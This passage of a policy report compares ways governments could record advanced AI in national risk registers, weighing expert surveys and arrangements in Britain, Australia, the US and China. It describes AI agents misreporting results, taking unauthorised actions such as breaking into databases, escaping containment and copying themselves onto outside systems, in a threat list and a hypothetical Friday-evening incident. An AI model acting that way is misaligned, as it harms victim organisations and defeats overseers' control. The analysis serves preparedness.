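METR's estimates for software tasks, which the Government Office for Science cited in 2026, suggest faster growth. They rose 180-fold in 23 months, doubling about every three months. A four-month doubling time lies between the two measured rates, although the measurements cover different kinds of work.

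| Interval | Length | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 assessment to its publication | 10 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| One year | 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2025 register to 2026 register | 18 months | 4.8 times | 23 times |
| CrowdStrike outage to a public entry | 24 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2022 assessment to its replacement | 27 months | 10 times | 108 times |
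| One Dutch analysis to the next, 2016 to 2022 | 36 months | 23 times | 512 times |

These figures illustrate the effect of delay but do not reconstruct what happened in each period, because the pace of progress varied. They also measure capability rather than danger. A model that can complete tasks 64 times as long does not make an emergency 64 times as likely, because defences may improve too and an attacker still has to choose a target.

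The growth matters most when a capability crosses a threshold. If models can complete one-hour tasks when officials finish an assessment, and breaking into a certain kind of power company would take an expert 40 hours, models would need a little over five doublings to manage the break-in. That would take about 43 months at the institute's rate, but only 21 months if capability doubles every four months.

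Suppose the government publishes the assessment after ten months and replaces it 18 months later. The entry stays sound for all 18 months at the slower rate, but at the faster rate it is wrong for the last seven, and planners reading it have no way to tell.

Publishing more often would shorten that period. Officials could also name, when they write an entry, the test result that would make them reopen it, such as a model completing a 20-hour intrusion without help for the first time. At the faster rate, they would then have four months before models reached 40 hours. The AI Security Institute already runs tests of this general kind, so an entry's owner could learn that a score was out of date without waiting for the next cycle or an attack.

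## What happens when experts score AI on a register's scales

A government can ask specialists to score AI to get a rough idea of where it would sit on a risk matrix before any official writes an entry. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on long-term policy, did this in its *AI Legislation Stress Test* of August 2025. It used the British method because Australia has no public national risk assessment.

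### The Australian study

Good Ancestors surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. They came from universities, law firms and AI companies, according to the study's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), which does not explain how they were recruited.

The experts considered five threats:

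- **Unreliable agent actions:** an AI agent tries to do what its user wants but does it badly, for example by inventing the results of a security test.
- **Unauthorised agent actions:** an agent competently does something its user never wanted, such as breaking into a confidential database to complete some market research.
- **Open-weight misuse:** someone downloads a publicly released model and strips out its safeguards.
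- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** AI makes it easier for more people to carry out a cyber attack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model that copies itself, improves itself or gets past its containment.

For each threat, the experts judged whether Australia's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be if it happened. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in economic cost. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or A$20 billion.

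The Australian study uses the same death thresholds as the British register but labels some of them differently. "Significant" harm starts at 41 deaths in the study and at 201 in the register. The table shows the shares of experts reported in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on Australia's cyber security strategy, with the middle answers converted into British scores. Some of the impact scores are inferred from those shares.

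| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least a 55% chance of moderate harm | At least 41 deaths, 81 casualties or A$200 million if it happens | UK likelihood and impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | 5 and 2 |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 5 and 2 |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 5 and 3 or 4 |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 5 and 4 |
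| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 4 and 5 |

Loss of control was the only threat that most of the experts (54 per cent) thought could be catastrophic. Forty-two per cent thought dangerous capabilities could be.

*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (Greg Sadler and others, The Strategist, 2025) reports a likelihood of 10 to 20 per cent over five years for loss of control. For access to dangerous capabilities, it reports 40 to 50 per cent, with 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage each year if it happened. Both percentage ranges match steps on the scale of likelihood phrases that British intelligence analysts use, so each is probably the median expert's choice from a list. The ranges do not show how far the experts disagreed.

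On the UK government's 2026 matrix, access to dangerous capabilities would fall in the same square as terrorist attacks in public places. Loss of control would join a pandemic and the loss of drinking water, the register's two most severe risks according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). Sadler's team also wrote that all five AI risks exceeded traditional national-security risks, such as terrorist attacks on public transport. That claim would be hard to defend using the 2026 matrix, where an attack in a public place has the same likelihood score as the two agent threats and an impact score two steps higher.

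The converted score for giving people access to weapons or hacking skills is too high, because such access leads to deliberate attacks, which British officials assess over two years instead of five. At a steady rate, a 40 to 50 per cent chance over five years is about 18 to 24 per cent over two, so the likelihood score falls from 5 to 4. The threat would then sit beside digital resilience failure and an outbreak of an emerging disease.

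The impact score for this threat is also uncertain, because the experts judged harm per year, while a register scores each emergency separately. Twenty attacks that each killed 25 people would score 4 if counted together as 500 deaths in a year, but each attack would score only 2 on its own.

### Whether losing control of AI is comparable to a pandemic

Sadler's team concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. The scores match those of the British pandemic scenario, which has a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years and the top score for impact, but the Australian experts reached their scores differently.

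British assessors score the likelihood and impact of a single worst-case scenario, as the UK Health Security Agency does for each health hazard. The Australian experts estimated the chance of any incident above a threshold of A$20 million, then judged how severe the harm could be. That threshold is very low for a national emergency. Optus, an Australian telephone company, set aside A$140 million after a single data breach in 2022.

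Suppose an expert believes there is a 15 per cent chance of a loss-of-control incident that kills at least nine people, and that worse incidents are progressively less likely. The percentages below are invented.

| Version of the emergency | Chance over five years | UK likelihood | UK impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 deaths | 15% | 4 | 2 |
| At least 41 deaths | 6% | 4 | 3 |
| At least 201 deaths | 2% | 3 | 4 |
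| More than 1,000 deaths | 0.5% | 2 | 5 |

Officials could base their scenario on any of these rows, as long as they took both scores from the same row. An expert answering the Australian questions might instead take the likelihood from the first row and the impact from the last, giving AI a 4 for likelihood and a 5 for impact. That would put AI in the same square as a pandemic, even though the expert thinks the catastrophe is 30 times less likely than the first row's likelihood figure.

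It is unclear how often this happened, because "potential severity" can be read in two ways. If the experts meant a typical outcome, then those who answered "catastrophic" thought an incident that passed the threshold was at least as likely as not to be a catastrophe. The 10 to 20 per cent chance of moderate harm would then imply at least a 5 to 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which still scores 4. If they meant the worst plausible outcome, the chance of catastrophe could be far lower.

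Taking the median answer to each question separately and then combining them can also produce a likely catastrophe that few of the experts expected. While 54 per cent rated loss of control as potentially catastrophic, only 18 per cent thought moderate harm likely, so at least 36 per cent must have held the first view without the second. Some may have pictured an unstoppable system that would probably never exist, and others an escape that would probably happen soon but be contained.

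The categories also split up the case that matters most for a register. AI agents that get out of a test and break into several organisations, as OpenAI's did in 2026, are both taking unauthorised actions and getting past their containment. The experts rated unauthorised actions as fairly likely and moderately harmful, and getting past containment as less likely and catastrophic, but nobody asked them about an emergency in between.

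The evidence for the pandemic entry is better. *Estimated Future Mortality Pathogens Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a modelling study from the Center for Global Development, puts the chance of an event as deadly as Covid-19 at 2 to 3 per cent a year, or about 10 to 14 per cent over five years. Both scores can therefore refer to a pandemic that kills far more than 1,000 people in Britain.

But the British may have mixed their scenarios too. The health department's estimate of 3 per cent a year counted all three pandemics of the twentieth century, while the scenario's death toll resembles only the worst of them, in 1918. One such pandemic a century would mean about a 5 per cent chance over five years, on the border between scores 3 and 4. The mismatch hardly affects the pandemic's place on the matrix, because the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 also killed well over 1,000 people in Britain.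 Mixing scenarios matters more for AI, because its mild and severe versions are up to three steps apart.

On one reading of the survey, it is therefore reasonable to say that the two have comparable scores. There is much less support for saying that the disasters would be comparable in size. The British scenario involves 840,000 deaths, while the experts who chose "catastrophic" for AI could have had in mind any death toll above 1,000, or only a very large economic loss.

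### A larger panel and a higher threshold

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) avoided the mismatch between likelihood and severity in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

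The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those within their expertise. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The probability of catastrophe therefore excludes less severe harm.

A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or something equally grave in another of ten areas of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, lists "global loss of privacy" and a lasting authoritarian takeover among the examples. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts scored it by the one that reached the highest level.

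The experts answered once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for some of the risks.

| Risk | No new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21% | 12% |
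| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With new measures, five stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent. These figures cannot be added together, because one catastrophe might involve several of the risks.

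Every figure in the table falls between 5 and 25 per cent, so all five risks would score 4 for likelihood in Britain with or without the measures. A government could therefore halve the chance of an AI catastrophe without changing the risk's position on its matrix.

Impact is harder to convert because the panel considered harm anywhere in the world. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's people and about 3 per cent of its economy. If the harm fell evenly, a million deaths worldwide would include about 8,000 in Britain, which scores 5, but a $100 billion global loss would include about $3 billion in Britain, which scores 4. Most of the 24 risks would also be unsuitable as register entries. For example, competition between developers is a cause of emergencies, and concentration of power is a chronic problem.

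The summary of MIT's study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper cites two such frameworks, both American guidelines on dam safety. Britain lists a pandemic at roughly that likelihood and can only prepare for it, but the owner of an unsafe dam can drain the reservoir. AI is more like the dam, because people decide whether to build and release each system.

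### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects). In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about two events that are easier to recognise than a catastrophe for privacy or democracy.

The first was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. If it did happen, the experts and superforecasters thought there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives a rough chance of 16 to 18 per cent by then.

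The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyber attack or from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. This order suggests officials should look first at how AI changes their existing entries for cyber attacks and digital failure.

The second event was a global catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant by then, and at 1 per cent if it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. For a catastrophe by 2100, the median estimates were 2 per cent in the slower scenario and 10 per cent in the faster one.

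On the British scale, 0.08 per cent scores 1 and 1 per cent lies between 2 and 3. A risk owner would therefore have to assume how fast AI will advance before choosing a score. Every owner whose risk involves AI would face the same choice, which is another reason to give them a shared assessment.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | Event | Place | Chance by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors | Loss of control causes more than nine deaths or A$20 million in costs | Australia | 10 to 20% |
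| Saeri and colleagues | AI with conflicting goals causes a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or equivalent harm | World | About 17%, or 9% with new measures |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Any AI-driven event kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | World | About 16 to 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | World | 0.08 to 1% |

The first three results are similar percentages for very different events. A$20 million is roughly one seven-thousandth of $100 billion, so the Australian experts were considering far smaller incidents, though in only one country. A reader who saw only the percentages might wrongly think that the surveys confirmed one another.

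The MIT panel and the forecasters disagree more than the table suggests. The forecasters' event could involve any kind of AI and as few as 50 deaths, yet they gave it no higher a probability than the MIT panel gave a catastrophe from a single kind of risk. Part of the gap may come from the definitions, since the MIT panel could count a collapse of privacy or democracy. It could also count losses that build up over years, whereas the forecasters had to imagine an event. The gap also comes partly from averaging, because a few very worried experts can pull up the means in the MIT study, while the forecasting survey reports medians, which are much less sensitive to extreme answers.

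The gap is largest for the worst outcomes, where the definition explains much of it. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 800 times the MIT threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier forecasting tournament produced much lower probabilities than theirs, and attribute this to the tournament's stricter definition.

The surveys' different time horizons matter less than they seem to, because each survey allows an estimate for around 2030. The longer horizons are still useful to planners. Experts who gave a slow-progress catastrophe a 0.08 per cent chance by 2030 gave it a 1 per cent chance by 2050, so a register that looks only five years ahead would miss most of the danger they expect.

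### The opinions of worried people

One objection to these scores is that people who study AI risk usually chose the subject because it worries them. Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI law, and the experts it surveyed also told it that current measures were inadequate. Only a fifth of the 826 people the MIT group invited, directly or through colleagues, completed its survey, and others put themselves forward. The group concedes in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that those who volunteer may be more concerned than other experts, and that each expert rated the risks closest to their own work. The two studies also overlap, because Saeri contributed to the Australian one and Sadler took part in the MIT one.

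A risk owner could get very different scores depending on whom they invite. An earlier project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

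Defenders of the surveys can reply that registers rely on expert judgement for other rare events. American officials asked experts how often nuclear terrorism might happen. Specialists in infectious disease presumably worry about it, but nobody would leave them off a pandemic panel for that reason. Experts can also underestimate risks, as happened before Covid-19, when Britain's scenario for emerging diseases was small.

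The reply is sound but incomplete. Disease specialists can use past outbreaks to correct their estimates, while AI specialists have very little evidence to correct theirs. British officials also have a panel from several fields check each assessment. A survey of AI risk specialists would be a reasonable first draft of an AI entry, but it could not replace that review.

The objection is weakest for smaller emergencies. Superforecasters gave the 50-death event a slightly higher chance than the AI experts did, so worry among specialists cannot explain that result. The institute's panel is also broader than the other two. Its 277 experts in an earlier round included 60 economists and 57 people from industry, as well as computer scientists and policy researchers, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences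 between these professions. Officials therefore have firmer grounds for scoring a moderate AI emergency than an extreme one.

Another objection came from a reader commenting on *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, an online post about the MIT study. The reader wondered whether the probabilities would change much if the experts had considered every source of risk instead of only AI. If not, AI might just have become associated with dangers that already existed. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about both, the median expert, assuming rapid progress, put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI. A British risk owner would need a similar comparison.

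Some of the forecasts can soon be tested. The median expert expected Americans to report to the FBI $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Results like these would show which forecasters understand how AI changes ordinary crime, and officials could give those people's answers more weight, although the results cannot prove anyone right about catastrophes.

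All three surveys closed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a government that wanted a score would need to survey experts again. It could describe one emergency in full, such as escaped agents disrupting 20 British organisations for three weeks, and ask a mixed panel to estimate both its likelihood and its harm.

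## Where advanced AI could be placed: the arrangements compared

Officials with a scenario and a score for an AI emergency would still have to decide where to put them. They have six main options:

- one or more acute entries in the risk register, for emergencies that an AI system causes
- a chronic entry in the analysis of long-term risks
- no entry, with AI noted as an amplifier under existing risks
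- a specialist register of AI risks, kept by the technology department
- a separate assessment of catastrophic risks
- a named type of emergency in the national response plan

Britain combines the chronic entry, the amplifier notes and the specialist register. The United States has a catastrophic-risk assessment, and China names AI security in its emergency plan. None of the national registers described so far appears to have an acute entry for loss of control over AI.

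Any of these arrangements is useful only if somebody prepares as a result. Five tests help compare them: whether the risk has a named owner, whether that owner has a duty to plan and run exercises, how quickly officials update the assessment, whether they can get information from AI developers, and whether the public can check the work.

### Britain's AI risk register

In February 2026 ministers received several written questions on AI and national security, including one about loss of control. Dan Jarvis answered it partly by pointing to the AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes such scenarios and, according to his answer in Parallel Parliament, covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK".

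Another question was about what mechanisms coordinate preparedness for loss of control across government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on 5 March that the AI Security Institute was researching whether models could evade human control, and that a fund called the Alignment Project was distributing up to £27 million for related research. He named no coordinating mechanism. He gave the same reply, word for word, when asked how DSIT defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition (both replies are in Parallel Parliament). The Cabinet Office published a short definition that October.

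Little else is public about the register. DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to identify and assess AI risks and keep the register, according to a later answer in Parallel Parliament. When asked early in 2024 how many risks were on it, DSIT gave no number but promised to start publishing the register that spring. A new government took office in July. By December, Lord Vallance, a minister and former chief scientific adviser, would say only that it was "considering how best to engage the wider public", as Parallel Parliament records. No version appears to have come out since.

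In February 2024 the minister Saqib Bhatti was asked whether DSIT had to act within a set time once a risk joined the register. He gave no deadline and said that in many cases another department was the risk owner (Parallel Parliament). In a separate answer that week, he said DSIT would handle measures that cut across departments. Measures against loss of control seem to fit that description, since escaped AI agents could reach any sector, but ministers have not publicly named an owner for the risk.

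In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the science and technology department with the business and trade department and moved responsibility for digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Peers used an urgent question to press the government on its plans for AI and science (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, 2026). The AI register probably moved to the merged department, but no public statement appears to confirm this.

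The Cabinet Office's responsibility for preparedness is clearer than that of individual departments. It runs the resilience system through its COBR Directorate, formed in 2025 by merging the teams for long-term resilience and short-term crisis response. (COBR is the government's system of crisis meetings.) Two days after the 2026 register came out, the security minister, Dame Angela Eagle, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that the Cabinet Office leads on catastrophic risks that spread between sectors. So it would probably coordinate the response to a large AI emergency. A lead department normally does the detailed planning, but the government has not publicly named one for loss of control.

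The government commissioned RAND's July 2025 study of loss-of-control preparedness, by Somani and colleagues, according to the House of Lords Library. But in October 2026 the Cabinet Office was still asking for help planning its response to a major incident involving AI agents.

### The case for a specialist register

The keepers of a specialist register can record a danger without first agreeing on a numerical probability, and they can consider misuse, system failure and loss of control together. The Federation of American Scientists' policymaker briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, notes that most institutions deal with one sector or policy area, while AI risks cut across them.

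A central team can also collect information that no single risk owner would see. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to log the risks of the AI they use and share the logs with the Central AI Risk Function. If enough departments did so, the team could learn how many public services relied on the same model.

People who need a separate AI register, such as hospital planners, can treat it as someone else's responsibility and never read it. Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office made this point about resilience in general. He told the Lords committee that if government invented a wholly distinct model for resilience, people would see it as "a separate and distinct task" instead of part of all their work.

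DSIT answered that its team identifies the right owner for each risk and works with that department. This division of labour is sensible, provided the department must then act. Without a public deadline or a published list of owners, nobody outside government can tell whether it acts.

### Adding AI to assessments that already exist

A chronic entry suits the gradual decline in human oversight. The House of Lords Library calls this decline passive loss of control, as distinct from cases where AI systems actively undermine oversight. It can happen because decisions become too fast or complex to check, staff trust automated results too much, or competition pushes firms to automate too far.

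The chronic entry does not currently require anyone to act, though. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report on resilience lists AI among the country's longer-term challenges, mentions jobs, social trust, cyber attacks and deepfakes, and promises to "continue to explore" them. Even if the entry had an owner and better measures, it would help only with the passive form, and there would still be no plan for what to do if an AI agent escaped.

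Amplifier notes reach people who already have a duty to plan, but when one AI system causes several emergencies, each risk owner sees only part of the problem.

A partial solution is to give every owner the same warning signs. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments track a small set of indicators, including how widely AI is spreading, how long systems can work on their own and how much they speed up research, and tie these to decisions in advance. In Britain, a result above an agreed level could require every affected owner to reopen an entry at once. This arrangement would still not make anyone responsible for tracing agents across the networks of twenty organisations.

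### Assessing only the worst cases

A separate catastrophic-risk assessment, like the one American law requires, covers the extreme and distant dangers that the British register handles badly. A government can add one without redesigning its ordinary emergency planning.

But most AI emergencies may be far smaller. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging incidents could become a normal part of life. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex technology. When a system's parts depend closely on one another and there is little slack, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and ordinary safety devices cannot prevent every accident. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to systems that already had this weakness.

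Jackson, who works at RAND, sees many possible futures between abundance and extinction. Jackson's earlier work with a colleague drew on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to describe plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Each fell well short of a national or global catastrophe, but enough of them together could cancel much of the benefit of AI.

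This argument draws on how other technologies have failed, and it could prove wrong if developers make agents much more reliable. If it is right, a government that assessed only catastrophes would miss most of the emergencies it had to deal with. Defenders of the separate assessment can fairly reply that it was never meant to cover these emergencies and that the ordinary register should. The catastrophic assessment would then supplement a register entry rather than replace it. Frequent accidents would also make the entry easier to write, because officials would finally have a record from which to estimate likelihood.

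### Naming AI in the emergency plan

China has taken a more direct approach. Its emergency plan of February 2025 names AI security, and its national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and divide the response into four phases, according to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026). The article described China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, but did not identify the agency that would lead the response or any exercise that had tested the plan.

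Officials can write a response plan without estimating how likely an emergency is. They only have to accept that one is possible and decide who would do what. Specialists disagree about the chance of losing control of advanced AI, which has held up an entry in the British risk assessment, but they may still agree on whom to contact in an emergency.

Australia has so far chosen to rely on its general arrangements. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents through the existing Australian Government Crisis Management Framework. That framework gives each type of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating body and a national plan, but AI does not fit neatly into any of the hazard types.

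The nearest type is a cyber incident, for which the cyber security minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. The framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. Two examples given in The Strategist fall outside this definition. A chatbot might coach somebody through making a biological weapon without anyone breaching a computer. A model might also evade its operator and copy itself, and the harm would then come from the model's own behaviour rather than a compromised system.

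The second example is less clear-cut than the first. An agent that copies itself onto other people's computers has usually broken into them, as OpenAI's agents did, so cyber specialists would be essential to the response. But they would also need the developer, the data-centre operators and people who understand how the model behaves, and the article says most of these have no experience of Australia's emergency system. It recommends bringing them in beforehand and deciding who may restrict access to a model, pause a service or isolate an affected system. It also recommends that the government rehearse these decisions in national exercises and set up lines of communication abroad, especially with the United States.

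The trigger could prove too broad. The contributors define an AI crisis as a threat to public safety or national security in which a frontier AI system is involved. As AI spreads, that could describe almost any emergency, including a flood in which forecasters use a frontier model. A narrower test would be whether officials need to stop, restrict or change an AI system to end the emergency. That would cover escaped agents and a faulty model that is still running, but leave most floods and ordinary cyber attacks to their usual plans.

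Dame Angela Eagle gave the Lords committee a broader reason to be wary of special structures. She said the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies, because a separate body would have to prepare for everything "without having any of the specialist knowledge". Much of the government's specialist knowledge about loss of control is in the AI Security Institute, so her argument supports making the department that oversees the institute the lead department, whether AI appears in the register, the response plan or both.

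### Giving AI an entry of its own

An acute entry for AI would connect it to the existing planning system of lead departments, expert reviewers and local planners. One new entry, for loss of control, might be enough, because current entries cover most cyber attacks and the sudden failure of a widely used system.

Severe space weather shows how little an entry can guarantee. A solar storm can damage satellites and power grids, and in 2026 the risk was in the same square of the matrix as digital resilience failure. In March of that year, the National Audit Office reported in *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) that exercises had been limited and that the centre of government did not fully understand how different sectors would respond, or even whether they would use special plans or generic ones. The National Audit Office saw DSIT's recent takeover of the risk as a chance to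 do better, but the government broke DSIT up four months after the report.

A supporter of an AI entry can answer that the auditors were able to compare a recognised national emergency with the plans for it, and ask a named department to explain the gaps. Nobody outside government can do this for the loss-of-control scenarios in the AI register.

Exercises are the part most likely to be put off. Ministers held a large pandemic exercise in 2025, and in July 2026 announced one for 2027 that will simulate an attack on the country. An AI entry would compete with 87 separate risks for a place in that programme. The Lords National Resilience Committee has since called for regular testing of plans, stress tests across sectors and a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience (*Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026). Eagle had argued against such a minister in July,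 saying that her work across the Home Office and Cabinet Office helped her see how risks were connected.

### Results of the five tests

The table compares the arrangements as governments now use them. No acute entry for loss of control appears to exist, so that row is based on how Britain treats other acute risks.

| Arrangement | Named owner | Duty to plan and exercise | Speed of updating | Access to developers' information | Public scrutiny |
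|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute entry | **Yes:** a lead department | **Mostly:** plans are required, but exercises can lag | **Good:** cycles take months, though publication is slower | **Weak:** voluntary | **Good:** a public scenario and scores, unless officials withhold them |
| Chronic entry (UK) | **No** | **No** | **Poor:** the next analysis may not appear until 2029 | **Weak:** voluntary | **Fair:** published, but with no measure of progress |
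| Amplifier notes (UK) | **Partly:** each listed risk has an owner, but the shared cause has none | **Partly:** only for the listed emergency | **Fair:** owners may update at different times | **Weak:** voluntary, and each owner may have to ask separately | **Poor:** no promise to publish the evidence on AI |
| Specialist register (UK) | **Partly:** a team keeps the list, but the owner of each risk is not public | **Unclear:** no public deadline, plan or exercise | **Probably good:** a standing team reviews it | **Fair:** the team works with the AI Security Institute, but access is voluntary | **Poor:** unpublished |
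| Catastrophic assessment (US) | **Yes:** the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA | **Mostly:** the law requires FEMA to plan | **Poor:** every ten years | **Uncertain:** depends on what developers share | **Good:** a public report |
| Named emergency type (China) | **Unclear** for AI | **Partly:** severity levels and response phases exist, but exercises are not documented | **Fair:** plans change slowly, but contain no scores to go out of date | **Uncertain:** depends on other laws | **Fair:** the plan is public, but outsiders may struggle to check how well it works |

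The acute entry does best overall, mainly because it does well on the first two tests, which deserve the most weight. Faster updates would not have made anyone act on Germany's 2012 pandemic scenario.

No British arrangement provides good access to developers' information, and moving AI from one list to another would not help. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, according to *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026. The report warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it identifies in Britain's framework include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

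In March Narayan said that the government would legislate on AI "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". That standard is hard to apply here, because companies hold much of the evidence and can choose whether to share it. An acute entry could make this problem more visible, because its owner would have to record which parts of the scenario were guesswork, and ministers could then see which guesses a reporting law would replace with facts.

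### One warning, two routes

Suppose that at six o'clock on a Friday evening an American developer tells the AI Security Institute that several agents have escaped from a test. The developer has shut down every copy it can find, but its logs show that the agents entered the systems of a British hospital trust, a payments company and a council. It does not know whether any copies are still running.

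Under the current arrangements, the institute's staff would probably understand the warning quickly and alert the National Cyber Security Centre and the team that keeps the AI register. That team could look up its loss-of-control scenarios and the departments it had identified as owners. Whether those scenarios come with a response plan is not public.

The three victims would belong to different sectors, each with its own plan for a cyber attack. Staff would isolate their networks and restore their systems from backups, which would help, but surviving agents might break back in or move on to other victims. The COBR Directorate could call the departments together at any time, but officials might have to decide that evening which department was in charge, who should speak to the developer, and whether three small break-ins justified disturbing ministers. The European officials in the 2026 table-top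 exercises lost time over a similar question.

Now suppose that the register has an acute entry for loss of control, owned by the department that oversees the institute. The department has written and practised a plan, which defines a national incident as one in which escaped agents have entered at least two organisations outside the developer. The duty officer can see from the logs that this has happened, and calls the COBR Directorate without waiting for a debate about whether the incident is national.

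The plan also includes out-of-hours contacts at the main developers and hosting companies. One official asks the developer to preserve its logs and send details of how the agents behave. The National Cyber Security Centre passes those details to hospitals, banks and councils across the country, including those that have noticed nothing. Other officials check which essential services use the developer's models, in case the developer has to switch the models off. Because the plan has already settled who is responsible, investigators are searching for further copies by Saturday morning.

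Several problems would remain on either route. Ministers could not compel the developer to hand over its logs, and nobody could confirm for certain that the last copy was gone. If the developer had said nothing until Monday, the response would have begun only when a victim noticed something wrong. If the owner had neglected the plan, as seems to have happened in part with space weather, the response that evening would be much the same as it would be today.

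Most of the advantage in this example comes from having an owner, a threshold and a rehearsed plan. Ministers could add all three to the loss-of-control scenarios in the AI register without publishing a score, and sooner than they could produce a new edition of the public register. But the hospital trust, the payments company and the council would still have no scenario to prepare with before that Friday.
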